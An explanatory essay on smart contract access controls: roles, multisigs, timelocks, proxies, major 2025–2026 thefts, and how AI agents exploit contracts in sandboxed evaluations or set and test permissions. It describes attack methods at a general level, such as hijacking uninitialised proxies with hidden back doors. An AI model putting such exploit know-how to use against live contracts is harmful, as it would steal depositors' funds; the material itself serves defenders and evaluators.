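# AI agents, smart contract access controls and exploit code that avoids detection

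## What smart contracts, access controls and exploits are

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds assets and runs when someone sends it a transaction. People use smart contracts to lend, trade and issue digital money without a bank or broker. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) puts the value of the open-source crypto assets they hold at more than $100 billion. A contract pays out whenever its rules permit, so the safety of the money depends on those rules. The most important of these are the access controls, which determine which accounts may call which functions.

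One skilled job is deciding who may call a smart contract's privileged functions and enforcing that decision in code. Another is writing exploit code that security tools do not detect. Exploit code uses a flaw to gain something the system should not allow, and it is written both by attackers and by the testers whom companies pay to imitate them. How well an AI agent does either job depends a good deal on what it can learn from its own failed attempts, which differs between the two jobs.

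### Accounts, keys and transactions

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers share. They add entries in blocks, each containing a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before it. Nobody can alter an old entry without redoing every later block and getting the rest of the network to accept the result. Ethereum's ledger stores programs as well as balances, and compatible chains such as Binance Smart Chain and Base run the same kind of code.

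The Ethereum project's guide *Ethereum accounts* describes two kinds of account. A person's account has a private key, a secret number 64 hexadecimal digits long. The owner signs every instruction with it, and anyone can check the signature without learning the key. The coins always stay on the ledger, so whoever has the key can spend them. A contract's account also has an address and a balance, but it is controlled by its code instead of a private key. A contract acts only when a transaction reaches it, directly or through another contract. Since a recent change to Ethereum, a person's account can also delegate to contract code, though the key holder can still cancel the delegation.

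A transaction is a signed instruction that names a recipient, an amount, a limit on the fee and, optionally, some data. When the recipient is a contract, the first four bytes of that data select the function to run and the rest supply its inputs, according to the companion guide *Transactions*. The sender pays a fee for the computation, which might be 0.0042 ether (Ethereum's own currency) for a plain transfer. A validator, one of the computers that extend the ledger, runs the code and puts the transaction into a block. If a check in the code fails, all the contract's changes are undone. Otherwise the changes stand, and once the network has finalised the block, only an attack costing many billions of dollars could reverse them.

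Any account can call a function that the contract's developer has marked public. Most functions are meant for anyone to use, as in a trading service, but a few need to be restricted. *Smart contract security*, also from the Ethereum project, gives the example of a toy vending machine. Anyone may call the function that buys an item, but the function that withdraws the takings first compares the caller's address with a stored owner's address and aborts if they differ. Access control is essentially a collection of such comparisons, together with a decision about which address goes into each. Larger projects divide the power among roles, or give it to a multisig, an account that acts only when several key holders sign. Even in the toy example, the developer can forget the comparison, or write it correctly but store the wrong address.

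### Public code, slow repairs and fast theft

Ordinary companies can keep their server code private and mend it overnight. Contract developers can do neither with any ease.

Every contract's bytecode, the low-level instructions that the network runs, is public, but its readable source is public only if the developers publish it, according to *Verifying smart contracts*. Descriptions often overstate how much is public. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, who tested AI agents on contracts in a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme and the research programme MATS, describe all source code as public on the blockchain. *Similar Match Bytecode*, from Etherscan, which runs a widely used website for browsing Ethereum, gives the share of contracts with verified source as about 1% of more than 67 million. The share is far higher among contracts that people trade. Xiao and colleagues counted some 39,000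 tokens that developers had launched on Binance Smart Chain over six months of 2025 and that changed hands at least once that September. About 23,500 of them, or 60%, had verified source.

A contract is "verified" when its published source compiles to the bytecode on the chain. This check doesn't test whether the contract behaves as it should. Under the looser and more common form of the check, the comments and variable names may differ from the originals, and a dishonest publisher can use them to mislead. Human auditors and language models therefore have to treat a function's name and comments with some suspicion when working out its purpose.

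Smart contracts are also hard to repair because their code cannot change after deployment. According to *Upgrading smart contracts*, by OpenZeppelin, a firm that publishes standard contract libraries, fixing a bug then means deploying a new version, moving all the old contract's records across by hand, and updating the contracts that interacted with the old one. Many projects avoid this with a proxy, a contract that keeps a fixed address and passes calls on to replaceable code. But a proxy adds a new privileged function, the one that replaces the code, and someone has to decide who may call it.

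An intruder who exploits a flaw in most software still has to find valuable data and sell it. In a smart contract, the code controls the money directly, and no person has to approve a payment. In November 2025, an attacker took more than $120 million from the trading application Balancer by exploiting a calculation that rounded in the wrong direction, according to Xiao and colleagues.

Thefts of this kind are about as old as Ethereum. In June 2016 an attacker drained 3.6 million ether from the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a contract. Days later, *Thinking About Smart Contract Security* (Buterin, 2016), by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, published a list of contract failures that the network's users had compiled. It classed the DAO theft as re-entrancy, in which one contract calls a second and the second calls back into the first. Other entries were simpler mistakes, such as developers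 mixing up the names of variables and functions, or a casino leaving the seed of its random numbers in public view. Victims of later thefts could seldom expect to have them reversed, but most of the Ethereum community adopted a changed ledger that undid the DAO theft. Those who objected kept using the old ledger under the name Ethereum Classic.

A defender may have only days to respond to a flaw, as a much smaller case shows. In October 2025, the agents that Xiao and colleagues were testing found an access control flaw in a contract that lets anyone launch a token. The contract collected trading fees and shared them with a beneficiary that the token's creator was supposed to name. If the creator left the field empty, the contract neither filled it in nor checked it, so any caller could claim to be the beneficiary and withdraw the fees. The researchers ran everything in simulation and found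 no way to contact the anonymous developer. Four days after the discovery, a real attacker independently used the same flaw to take about $1,000.

### Flaw, proof of concept and exploit

Suppose the latch on a hotel room door has a flaw and does not catch when the door swings shut slowly. A guest who shows the manager that the "locked" door can be pushed open, and takes nothing, has given a proof of concept, while a thief who gets in the same way and steals a suitcase has used an exploit.

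In a smart contract, the flaw might be a withdrawal function that doesn't check whether the caller is the owner. A proof of concept would be a short test, run on a private copy of the blockchain, showing that someone other than the owner can call the function successfully. An exploit would be code that calls the function and takes the contract's balance. Security researchers call the flaw a zero-day if the contract's maintainers don't know about it.

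Official definitions of a vulnerability differ on whether the flaw must be in the code. *Software Vulnerability*, from the American standards agency NIST, defines it as a "security flaw, glitch, or weakness found in software code". *Vulnerability*, from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the reporting of such flaws, covers any set of conditions that allows someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy", including conditions caused by configuration or design decisions. This broader definition fits access control in contracts better. If a developer stores the wrong address as the owner's, the wrong person can empty the account even though every line of code works as written.

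The word "exploit" is used even more loosely. CERT/CC's *Exploits, Malware, and Incidents* applies it to any software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect, even if that effect is only a demonstration. By that definition, every working proof of concept is an exploit. The narrower sense, in which an exploit gains its user money or control, is more helpful for judging what an AI agent can do, because demonstrating a vulnerability and profiting from it can require very different amounts of skill.

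Defenders track how close a flaw is to being exploited. CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity* separates flaws with no known exploit code, flaws with a public proof of concept, and flaws that people have attacked or for which ready-made attack tools exist. Older versions of the scale noted that a proof of concept might need "substantial hand tuning by a skilled attacker" before it worked on deployed systems. Exploits for smart contracts can need very little tuning, because a test on an exact copy of the chain uses the same code and balances as the original. Transactions that empty a contract on the copy may well empty the real one, provided that nothing has changed in the meantime.

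### What an agent adds to a language model

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. It can offer an opinion on whether a contract has a flaw, but a wrong opinion may look just like a right one. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and deciding what to do next. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the actions and returns the results. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide from December 2024, stresses that the agent needs "ground truth" at each step, such as the output of a program it has just run. The guide distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a developer fixes the order of the steps beforehand. Fixed steps suit routine work but work poorly for an unfamiliar contract, because nobody knows in advance how many dead ends it holds.

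Xiao and colleagues built a harness that copies a blockchain as it stood at a chosen block and runs the copy inside a sealed environment. The agent receives the contract's source code and details such as its token balances. It has a command line, a file editor, standard developer tools for compiling contracts and sending test transactions, and a tool that finds the best route for swapping one token into another. It starts with a million units of simulated currency and has 60 minutes, during which it can write a script, run it and revise it if it fails. At the end the harness runs the finished script and checks only whether the agent's balance has grown by at least 0.1 units, a threshold the researchers set so that tiny trading gains would not count as theft. In the main evaluation each model had eight attempts at each contract, and its best one counted.

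Such limits make up an agent's budget. An evaluator can cap the time, money, turns or tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). These caps strongly affect results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, that success on its hacking tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. Agents solved around 8% of the tasks only when the institute raised the cap from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher cap, an average run still cost only about $10, which is very little compared with the cost of a specialist's time.

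An evaluator can use a budget for one long run, in which the agent finds and corrects its own mistakes, or for many short runs, in the hope that one succeeds. In *More compute, more capability*, a later study by AISI, no model could complete a simulated network attack called The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. A failed test may therefore mean only that the evaluator stopped the agent too soon.

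### What the agent can find out

Extra attempts help most when the agent can tell a good attempt from a bad one. An agent trying to steal from a contract, with no concern for stealth, nearly always can, because it can send its transactions to a test chain, a private blockchain where nothing has real value, and see at once whether the funds moved. OpenAI, which built its test of agents with the investment firm Paradigm, found that agents did best at this task, where the goal is explicit and they can keep trying until the contract is empty. They did worse at finding and repairing flaws, and some stopped searching after the first flaw. When an agent reported a problem that the human auditors had not listed, OpenAI could not reliably tell whether the agent had found something new or was mistaken.

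Developers setting access controls have no signal that good. They can test whether the vending machine's withdrawal function refuses a stranger. A passing test shows that the check works, but not that the stored address is the one the project intended, or that a single person should have had the power to withdraw at all. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that code meets a specification, can establish more than testing, but somebody must first write a specification that states what the owner wants. Much of that may exist only in the heads of the people who run the project, which is presumably why CERT/CC's definition refers to implicit policies. Some permission mistakes can be detected because they let a stranger make money, as the empty beneficiary field did. But if an administrator has more power than anyone intended, there is no such evidence until the administrator uses it.

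An agent can have a working exploit without knowing whether it avoided detection, because the defenders have that information, if it exists. Detection here is done by security products on computers and networks and by services that monitor blockchains, and doesn't include AI developers' oversight of their models. For example, a contract's team can set a monitoring tool to alert them whenever a single withdrawal exceeds some amount. The sender sees that the transaction went through, but may learn of the alert only when the team pauses the contract, or never.

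AISI's later study gives some reason to think this will limit how much a bigger computing budget helps. Extra computing helped most where agents could check their own work, by running code or trying an exploit, and little where feedback was weak or absent. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model levelled off within its usual budget. Medical questions are very different from evading detection, though, and AISI lists the role of feedback as an open question.

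## How access control in a smart contract works and why it was hard to get right

The toy vending machine only needs to compare the caller's address with the owner's. A working lending or trading contract may need dozens of such checks, and not only for withdrawals. *Improper Access Control*, a page from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for developers, mentions minting tokens, voting, pausing, upgrading and changing the owner. *Designing Secure Access Control for Smart Contracts*, a guide by the blockchain security firm Halborn, gives the example of MakerDAO, a lending project that restricts who may submit asset prices. A false price could let somebody borrow far more than their collateral is worth.

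MITRE, which maintains a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, divides access control mistakes into two kinds. In a specification error, somebody grants the wrong permission, such as by storing the wrong address for the vending machine's owner. In an enforcement error, the program fails to apply the permission that its administrator chose, for example because the programmer forgot to compare the caller's address with the owner's. Good libraries and testing tools can prevent many enforcement errors, but they help much less with specification errors, because the right permissions depend on what the owner wants.

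### One owner, then several roles

The simplest scheme, like the vending machine's, stores a single owner. Solidity, the main language for Ethereum contracts, lets a developer write the check that the caller is the owner once, as a "modifier", and attach it by name to each function that needs it. The obvious mistake is to leave the modifier off. OWASP gives the example of the HospoWise hack, in which the function that destroys tokens had no check, so anyone could destroy other people's tokens.

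The comparison also has to use the right address. A contract can read the address of the account that signed the transaction and the address of the account or contract that made the immediate call. Checking the signer is a mistake because, if the owner uses an unrelated malicious contract, that contract can call the owner-only functions and pass the check, since the owner signed the transaction. Checking the immediate caller prevents this, but it needs care where an intermediary forwards requests for many users, because the immediate caller is then always the intermediary.

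Even a correct access check can't protect a contract if an attacker has the owner's key. In March 2025 an attacker took over the wallet that the developers of Zoth, a finance project, had used to deploy their contracts. Its key controlled upgrades, so the attacker installed new code and withdrew $8.4 million, according to OWASP's *SC01:2026* (2026). If the owner loses the key, nobody can call the owner's functions again. The same happens if the owner mistypes the new address when transferring ownership. The audit firm Zealynx (2026) therefore recommends a two-step transfer, in which the old owner keeps control until the new owner accepts from the new address.

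Roles divide the owner's power. The contract keeps a list of accounts for each role, and each restricted function checks that the caller is on the relevant list. Each role also has an administrator role, whose holders can grant or revoke it. In OpenZeppelin's standard library, one default administrator role controls every role, including itself, unless the developer changes this. Under that default, an account with the administrator role can grant itself every other role, even if the project assigns those roles to separate accounts.

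Revoking a role is easier to forget than granting one. OWASP's page on access control shows a faulty contract for a pool of tokens, then a repaired version with governance and guardian roles. In the repaired version, governance can call a function to set a new guardian, but the function adds the new account without removing the old one. If the team calls it because a thief has the old guardian's key, the thief remains a guardian until somebody revokes the role separately. A guardian in this sample can send the pool's own balance to any address.

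### Several keys instead of one

A multisig is itself a contract, with a list of key holders and a threshold for how many must sign. It checks that enough different holders have signed exactly the same transaction, then executes it.

The gain is easy to calculate if the keys are independent. Suppose that each of n keys falls into an attacker's hands with probability q over some period, say a year. A k-of-n multisig is compromised when at least k keys fall, and the probability of that is

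P = Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j keys out of n. Take a 3-of-5 multisig and q = 5%. The chance that exactly three keys fall is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.113%. Four or five keys add another 0.003%. The total is about 0.12%, against 5% for a single key, so the multisig is some 43 times safer.

A higher threshold also raises the risk of being locked out. With the same q, a thief would get all the keys of a 5-of-5 multisig about once in three million years. But losing any one key would freeze the multisig permanently, and if each holder has a 5% chance of losing their key, the chance of that is 23%. A 3-of-5 multisig still works after any two keys are lost.

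The assumption that a multisig's keys are compromised independently is weak, because the signers are usually colleagues, and the same attacker can approach them all with the same fake job offer or urgent request. Suppose a multisig requires three of five signatures. In nine years out of ten nobody targets the team and no key is compromised, while in the tenth a skilled group goes after all five signers and succeeds with each half the time. Each key then has an average risk of 5% a year. The attackers have a 50% chance of getting at least three keys in the tenth year, so the multisig's average risk is 10% × 50% = 5% a year, the same as a single key's.

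Signers often share software too. If c is the chance that an attacker controls the page where all the signers review transactions, the risk rises from P to c + (1 − c) × P. With c = 1%, the risk for the 3-of-5 multisig is about 1.1%, nearly ten times what it would be if signers could only be compromised independently, and adding more signers cannot bring it below 1%.

The exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion this way in February 2025, though the thieves stole no signer's key. According to Zealynx, which draws on several firms' investigations, they first took over the computer of a developer at Safe, which makes multisig software, and on 19 February they replaced the code behind Safe's signing page. Two days later, three signers approved what the page displayed as a routine transfer of ether. The attackers' code had substituted a transaction that gave them control of the account, and they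 took about 401,347 ether. The signers' hardware wallets, small devices that keep a key off the computer, could not show the transaction in readable form, so the signers approved it without seeing what it would do.

*Software Supply Chain Security of Web3* (2025) uses the same theft to show that tampering with shared code in a wallet can directly change where the money goes, whereas in ordinary software it mostly threatens a service's availability and confidentiality. Zealynx advises signers to use a device that displays the actual transaction, or to simulate its effect before they sign. This helps only if the display or simulation doesn't come from the same compromised page.

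### Delays, pauses and replaceable code

A timelock commonly sits between the multisig and the contract it controls. The multisig submits an instruction, the timelock records it publicly, and nobody can execute it until a fixed period has passed, perhaps two days. The timelock checks only that somebody with the right role queued the instruction and that the time is up, so the protection depends on people reading the queue and cancelling a bad instruction, or at least withdrawing their money before it executes. If nobody reads the queue, an attacker with the multisig's keys can queue a malicious instruction and wait out the delay. A timelock also fails if its administrator can shorten the delay at will, or if the developers forgot to put a powerful function under its control.

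Timelocks also delay repairs. The agents built by Xiao and colleagues found the flaw in the token-launching contract four days before a real attacker robbed it, so a fix behind a seven-day timelock would have come too late. Teams therefore like to keep an emergency route around the timelock, which they then have to protect as well.

The usual emergency measure is a pause. The contract stores a yes-or-no flag, and each function that moves money checks it first. Project teams often let a single key trigger the pause, because it has to happen quickly and freezing a contract is less dangerous than emptying it. But whoever steals that key can lock up everybody's deposits until someone else lifts the pause. A pause also doesn't stop a function whose developer left out the check.

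Above all, a pause may come too late. When an attacker took 3,761 units of a staked-ether token from the trading project Cork in May 2025, the team immediately paused all its contracts, according to Cork's *May 28 2025 Exploit Post-Mortem* (2025). This protected the remaining markets but did not recover the tokens. If a theft takes only one transaction, the team has no time to pause the contracts before it is complete.

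A proxy contract holds the money and records but runs code from a second contract, called the implementation. An upgrade points the proxy at a different implementation. Whoever can upgrade the proxy can therefore replace all the checks inside the implementation, so the check on who may upgrade matters more than any of them. Zealynx cites 2025 research that found that about 54% of Ethereum contracts were proxies.

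Proxies also make it harder to set a contract's owner safely. An ordinary contract sets its owner in a constructor, code that runs once, when the contract is created. This doesn't work behind a proxy, because the implementation's constructor writes to the implementation's storage, not the proxy's. Developers therefore write an ordinary function, usually named "initialize", that records the owner in the proxy. It has to work exactly once, and the right person has to call it. If the developers create the proxy in one transaction and initialise it in another, anyone can call the function in between and become the owner.

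OWASP's *SC10:2026 Proxy & Upgradeability Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes how attackers in 2025 scanned several blockchains for new proxies, initialised them before the developers could, and pointed them at implementations with a hidden back door. The back doors went unused for months, and audits missed them. In July 2025 the attackers used one in the token of Kinto, a finance project, to create new tokens for themselves, and stole $1.55 million. OWASP puts the losses across all the affected projects at more than $10 million. OpenZeppelin (2026) gives the campaign its own entry in a review of the previous year, under the name "Clandestine Proxy in the Middle of Proxy". Developers can prevent this attack by creating and initialising the proxy in the same transaction.

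An upgrade can break an access check that used to be correct. A contract stores its variables in numbered slots, and the new implementation must keep each existing variable in the same slot. If a developer adds a variable at the top of the list, the line that compares the caller with the owner may read a slot that holds some other value. That line is the same in both versions, so comparing them function by function won't reveal the mistake.

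### A vault with four roles and six functions

Imagine a vault that takes deposits of a digital dollar and lends them out for interest. Anyone may deposit money and withdraw their own. Beyond that the vault has six privileged functions and four roles. The governor is a 3-of-5 multisig that acts through a two-day timelock. The manager moves deposits among a fixed list of lenders. The guardian is one key on a server that stays online day and night, so that it can react within minutes. The treasurer collects the vault's fees. The team wants this policy:

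| Function | Governor | Manager | Guardian | Treasurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move deposits between lenders | no | yes | no | no |
| Collect fees | no | no | no | yes |
| Set the fee | yes | no | no | no |
| Pause | no | no | yes | no |
| Lift the pause | yes | no | no | no |
| Replace the code | yes | no | no | no |

The table has 24 cells, each with a yes or a no, so there are 2^24 = 16,777,216 possible policies. All of them would compile and run, but the team wants only one, or perhaps a handful, since a few cells are matters of judgement. For example, two sensible teams could disagree about whether the manager should also be able to pause the contract. That would add a second person watching for trouble, but also a second key that a thief could use to freeze everyone's money.

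Other cells have a clear right answer. Suppose a developer attaches the wrong modifier and the guardian can replace the code. The team kept the guardian's key on an online server because a thief could only have used it to stop the vault for a while. Now a thief with that key can immediately install code that pays out every deposit, because the guardian bypasses both the multisig and the timelock. If each key has a 5% chance of being stolen each year, independently of the others, the yearly risk that a thief can replace the code rises from 0.12% to just over 5%.

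Ordinary tests could easily miss this error. A developer will test that the guardian can pause, that the governor can replace the code, and that a stranger can do neither, and all these tests will pass. To catch the error, someone has to test that the guardian *cannot* replace the code, which means checking the 18 noes as carefully as the 6 yeses. The opposite mistake, denying the guardian the right to pause, does less harm on a normal day, but without a test the team would discover it during a theft.

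The table also leaves out who may appoint whom. Each of the four roles might be allowed to appoint any of the four, which adds 16 cells and raises the number of possible policies to 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion. These permissions can override the rest of the table. A manager who can appoint governors can get all the governor's powers in two steps, even if the manager's own column doesn't grant them. The two-day wait still applies if the timelock guards the functions themselves.

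MITRE advises developers to map roles carefully to data and functions. For this vault, the map would fit on one sheet of paper, but in real projects nobody may ever have written one. The permission checks are scattered across modifiers in several contracts, and the blockchain, not the source code, records which accounts currently hold each role.

### Coding errors and stolen keys

Access control is first in the OWASP Smart Contract Top 10 for 2026, ahead of faulty business logic and price manipulation. Re-entrancy, the flaw behind the DAO theft, is eighth, and proxies and upgrades are a separate category, in tenth place. OWASP (2026) calls the list "forward-looking" and uses incidents and survey answers from 2025 to project which risks will matter most in the year ahead. The ranking is therefore partly a forecast, and first place doesn't mean that access control flaws cost the most money.

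Zealynx reports that the incident data covers 122 separate incidents in 2025, with losses of about $905 million from contracts only. That total must exclude Bybit, whose loss alone was far larger, even though Zealynx uses Bybit as its main example of an access control failure. A separate list from the same OWASP project, the Alternate Top 15 Web3 Attack Vectors, covers compromised multisigs, governance abuse and attacks on infrastructure, according to a press release carried by CyberNewswire (2026).

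OWASP's access control page lists incidents caused by stolen keys alongside those caused by coding errors. Zoth is an example of the first kind, since the attacker used a stolen key and the upgrade check itself worked. Cork is an example of the second. It had written a function for the exchange Uniswap to call during each trade, but the function did not check that the caller was Uniswap, so the attacker called it directly with invented inputs. BlockSec's *#6 Cork Protocol Incident* (2026) identifies a second, independent flaw, in a pricing formula that went wrong as contracts neared expiry, and the attacker needed both flaws to take about $12 million. Cork had commissioned several audits before launch.

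The third case on the page is Balancer, whose classification is disputable. OWASP points to a function that compared the caller's address with a "sender" address that the caller had supplied, so anyone could pass the check. It adds that the attacker combined this with a rounding error. Xiao and colleagues and Zealynx attribute the theft to the rounding error alone. Balancer's loss of about $128 million would make up some 14% of the $905 million, so its classification noticeably affects any ranking of categories by money lost.

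More recent counts also suggest that faulty code and stolen keys need separate treatment. The security firm CertiK counted 344 incidents and $1.316 billion in losses in the first half of 2026, according to DeepStrike's *Web3 Security Statistics* (2026). Code flaws were the most frequent cause, with 204 incidents. Compromised wallets cost more than $444 million, about a third of the losses. A tool that removed every coding error would prevent most of these incidents, but some of the largest thefts would still be possible.

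### KelpDAO, April 2026

In the largest of these cases in 2026, the contracts worked and nobody stole a signing key. KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token that represents staked ether, and runs a bridge that lets the token move between blockchains. A contract on Ethereum holds rsETH and releases it when it receives a message from another chain that someone has given up the same amount there. The contract can't check the other chain directly, so it relies on verifiers, which are outside services that monitor that chain and sign a statement that the message is genuine.

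KelpDAO's bridge used a messaging system from the company LayerZero, in which each application chooses its own verifiers and how many of them must agree. This works much like a multisig, since an attacker has to deceive as many verifiers as the application requires. According to LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026), KelpDAO had once required two out of two verifiers and later cut this to one out of one, leaving only LayerZero's own. An ordinary account with a single key could change the setting.

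According to LayerZero's report, the attack began on 6 March, when somebody tricked one of the company's developers into downloading a malicious code project. The security software on the developer's laptop did not detect the malware. From 30 March the attackers used the developer's stolen login sessions to explore the company's cloud systems. Between 16 and 18 April they tampered with two of the servers that supplied the verifier with data about the other chain. The servers sent false data to the verifier but correct data to LayerZero's monitoring tools. At 16:30 on 18 April the attackers flooded an outside data provider with traffic, which left the verifier with only the two corrupted servers. At 17:35 the bridge released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million.

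According to LayerZero, the verifier's signing keys stayed safe throughout. The contract correctly accepted the signature as valid, because the real verifier had signed a false message with its real key. The failures were in the protection of the verifier's data sources and, before that, in the choice to rely on one verifier. OpenZeppelin's *Lessons from KelpDAO Hack* discusses the code under the heading "The Contracts Were Fine!" Runtime Verification, a firm that specialises in mathematical proofs about code, agrees in *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) that the contract did what its designers intended. The money left in one transaction, and KelpDAO paused its contracts only after it had noticed the suspicious activity, according to its own post quoted by Parameter (2026).

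The two companies disagree about who was responsible for the setting. The day after the theft, LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026) called the incident "a direct consequence of their single-DVN setup" ("DVN" is LayerZero's term for a verifier). According to crypto.news' *Kelp DAO blames LayerZero defaults for $290m rsETH bridge disaster* (2026), KelpDAO replied that the setup "followed LayerZero's documented defaults" and that the compromised servers were LayerZero's. After the full report came out in May, KelpDAO added that LayerZero had approved the setup, according to the news site The Defiant.

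These claims could all be true, because a customer can lower a setting to the supplier's documented default with the supplier's approval. OpenZeppelin notes that LayerZero's best-practice guidance recommended several verifiers, but that setups with only one remained common. In MITRE's terms this was an error of specification, though it is unclear whose specification it was.

A second verifier would have helped only if it had used different data, because two verifiers reading from the same corrupted servers would both have signed the false message, just as Bybit's three signers all trusted the same page. LayerZero's verifier now requires agreement among several independent data sources, and the company is raising its default to at least three verifiers. It also recommends that a multisig control changes to the setting. Mandiant and CrowdStrike attribute the theft to North Korea with high confidence,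 and with medium confidence to the group that LayerZero holds responsible for the Bybit theft.

### What automatic checkers could find

Auditors had useful automatic tools well before language models could help. Static analysers examine code without running it. Slither, a widely used one, has detectors for unprotected upgrade functions, functions that send money to an arbitrary address, functions that let anyone destroy the contract, and faulty modifiers. Zealynx recommends these detectors as a first pass. More elaborate analysers trace data through the program to find stored addresses that the contract compares with the caller, and then look for functions that can change those addresses. If a stranger can overwrite the owner's address, the owner check is worthless, and an analyser can establish this without understanding what the contract is for.

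Other tools test whether a contract satisfies a stated property. For access control, OWASP suggests the property that no address without privileges can divert funds or seize administrative control. A fuzzer tries to break the property with many random calls. A symbolic tool treats the inputs as unknowns and explores every path the program could take, up to some limit. When one of these tools finds a violation, it can usually produce the exact calls that cause it, which makes the result easy to confirm.

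These tools work best when somebody has already stated who should have which privileges. Otherwise they fall back on general rules, even though the same code can be right in one contract and wrong in another. For example, the vault's deposit and fee-setting functions both let a caller change a stored number, but everyone should be able to deposit and only the governor should be able to set the fee. A tool that flags every unguarded function of this kind will raise a false alarm about deposits in every vault, and auditors will soon stop reading its reports. If it flags none of them, it will miss the unguarded fee function. According to *insufficient access control on sensitive functions*, an unsigned set of research notes, tools can detect a missing modifier, but working out which functions need one "requires understanding the contract's business logic".

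Tools can find some access control mistakes by looking for inconsistency. If five functions that change a variable all check for the governor and a sixth doesn't, the sixth is probably a mistake. This method catches forgotten checks but not a policy that is wrong throughout. In the vault whose guardian can replace the code, the contract checks for the guardian role every time, and nothing in the code shows that this policy is worse than the other 16.8 million.

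Even in OWASP's short sample contracts, much of the developer's intention lies outside the executable code. The faulty version stores an owner's address, but no function ever compares it with anything. Only the word "owner" and a few comments suggest that some functions should be restricted, and a tool that works from bytecode has neither. In the repaired version, governance or a guardian may make emergency withdrawals according to a comment, but the code allows only guardians to do so, and governance would first have to appoint itself. A human auditor would ask the developer whether the comment or the code is wrong. The older tools ignored comments. Language models can read comments, names and documentation alongside the code, which is one reason for trying them.

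Reading a project's documents would not always have been enough, since they may be incomplete or wrong. In KelpDAO's case, a checker would have found one required verifier and a contract that correctly demanded one signature. A program can easily reject any setting below two, but somebody first had to decide that one was too few. Until the theft, LayerZero's policy was to sign under whatever configuration the customer chose. Its verifier no longer signs where it is the only one required.

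## How an AI agent sets, checks and repairs access controls

Suppose the team behind the vault gives an agent the source code and a page of notes, and asks it to set up the permissions. The agent has to turn the notes into a table of roles and functions, turn the table into code, deploy the code, and confirm that the right accounts have the right permissions. It can check much of this by running code. But if the notes leave out who should have a permission, only the team can decide.

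### From the notes to a list of roles

Under OpenZeppelin's published instructions for coding agents, the agent first searches the project for existing contracts, changes those instead of writing new ones, and reports any file it cannot open. It can verify that it has read everything, but not that the project's notes are complete or up to date. If the team wrote that the guardian may "stop the vault in an emergency", this could mean only pausing the vault or also calling deposits back from the lenders, so the agent has to ask.

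Next the agent lists every function that can change the vault's records. *Entry Point Analyzer*, a set of agent instructions from the security firm Trail of Bits, has the agent run Slither to get this list and each function's modifiers. The agent then sorts the functions by who can call them: anyone, the holders of some role, or only other contracts. It marks a function for human review when the answer is unclear, for instance because the contract checks the caller against a list of trusted addresses that can change. It must also read each modifier's code, even if the modifier's name seems clear.

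For the vault, this list is longer than the team's table of six functions. A vault built on OpenZeppelin's library also inherits functions to grant, revoke and give up roles, and it has the function that initialises the proxy. The team may never have thought about who can call these.

Assigning a role to each function takes judgement. The agent can go by names (a treasurer presumably collects fees), the checks on neighbouring functions, and what similar contracts do. This evidence suggests what the team probably wants, but it can't prove that any assignment is right. The agent should at least ask the team whether the manager may pause the vault and who may appoint whom.

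### Writing the checks and the deployment script

An agent that writes its own permission checks can get them subtly wrong, so library publishers want agents to reuse the checks in their libraries. According to OpenZeppelin, coding agents tend to rely on outdated versions of its library from their training data, or write a pause feature from scratch when a tested one exists. The firm instructs agents to search the library first and write custom code only as a last resort. OpenZeppelin's *Introducing Contracts MCP* describes a generator that agents can call to produce standard contracts, such as tokens and voting systems, from templates. OpenZeppelin warns users to review the results, since the agent decides when and how to use the generator.

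The firm's announcements include no figures on how much these tools reduce errors. The tools also can't determine which roles the vault should have. The library's check for the guardian role runs the same way even if it is attached to the wrong function.

Mistakes in deployment can also undermine access controls, even when the code is correct. In an example from OpenZeppelin's *Access Control*, the guide to its permission library, the account that deploys a contract receives the default administrator role. In the vault, that account, probably a single key on a developer's computer, could make itself governor and bypass both the multisig and the timelock. The deployment script therefore has to give the administrator role to the timelock and then make the deployer give it up. If the deployer gives it up first, nobody can appoint or remove anyone again without replacing the code.

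The script must also give the governor role to the timelock's address, not the multisig's. If the multisig holds the role directly, three signers can replace the code without the two-day wait.

The timelock also has an administrator, by default the account that deployed it. While that account keeps its rights, it can change who may queue or execute instructions without going through the timelock. Once it gives them up, any such change has to go through the timelock, but if three of the five signers then lose their keys, nobody can ever use the governor's functions again. The agent can write the script to keep or give up the rights, and the owner has to decide which risk is worse.

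Larger projects can keep all their permissions in one contract, which OpenZeppelin calls an AccessManager. It stores one permitted role for each function, much like the team's table, so the agent can compare the two line by line. However, its rules apply only to functions with the "restricted" modifier. If the developer leaves that modifier off the function that sets the fee, anyone can set the fee, even though the AccessManager lists the governor as the only permitted caller.

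### Testing the noes and reading back the roles

The agent can now deploy everything on a local test chain and call each function from seven accounts: the four role holders, the multisig calling directly instead of through the timelock, the account that deployed the vault, and an unrelated account. With six functions, that makes 42 calls, of which 6 should succeed and 36 should fail. If the developer has let the guardian replace the code, one of the 36 will succeed and expose the mistake.

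A failed call doesn't prove that the permission check works, because the call may have failed for another reason. Suppose the guardian shouldn't be able to replace the code, and its attempt fails only because the test supplied an invalid address for the new code. The test passes, but the guardian can still replace the code by using a valid address. The agent therefore has to confirm, from the error that the contract returns, that the permission check stopped the call. It should also confirm that the same call succeeds when the governor makes it.

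Granting and revoking the four roles adds 7 × 4 × 2 = 56 calls. The agent can run these too, but it can't tell which results are right until the team says who may grant or revoke each role.

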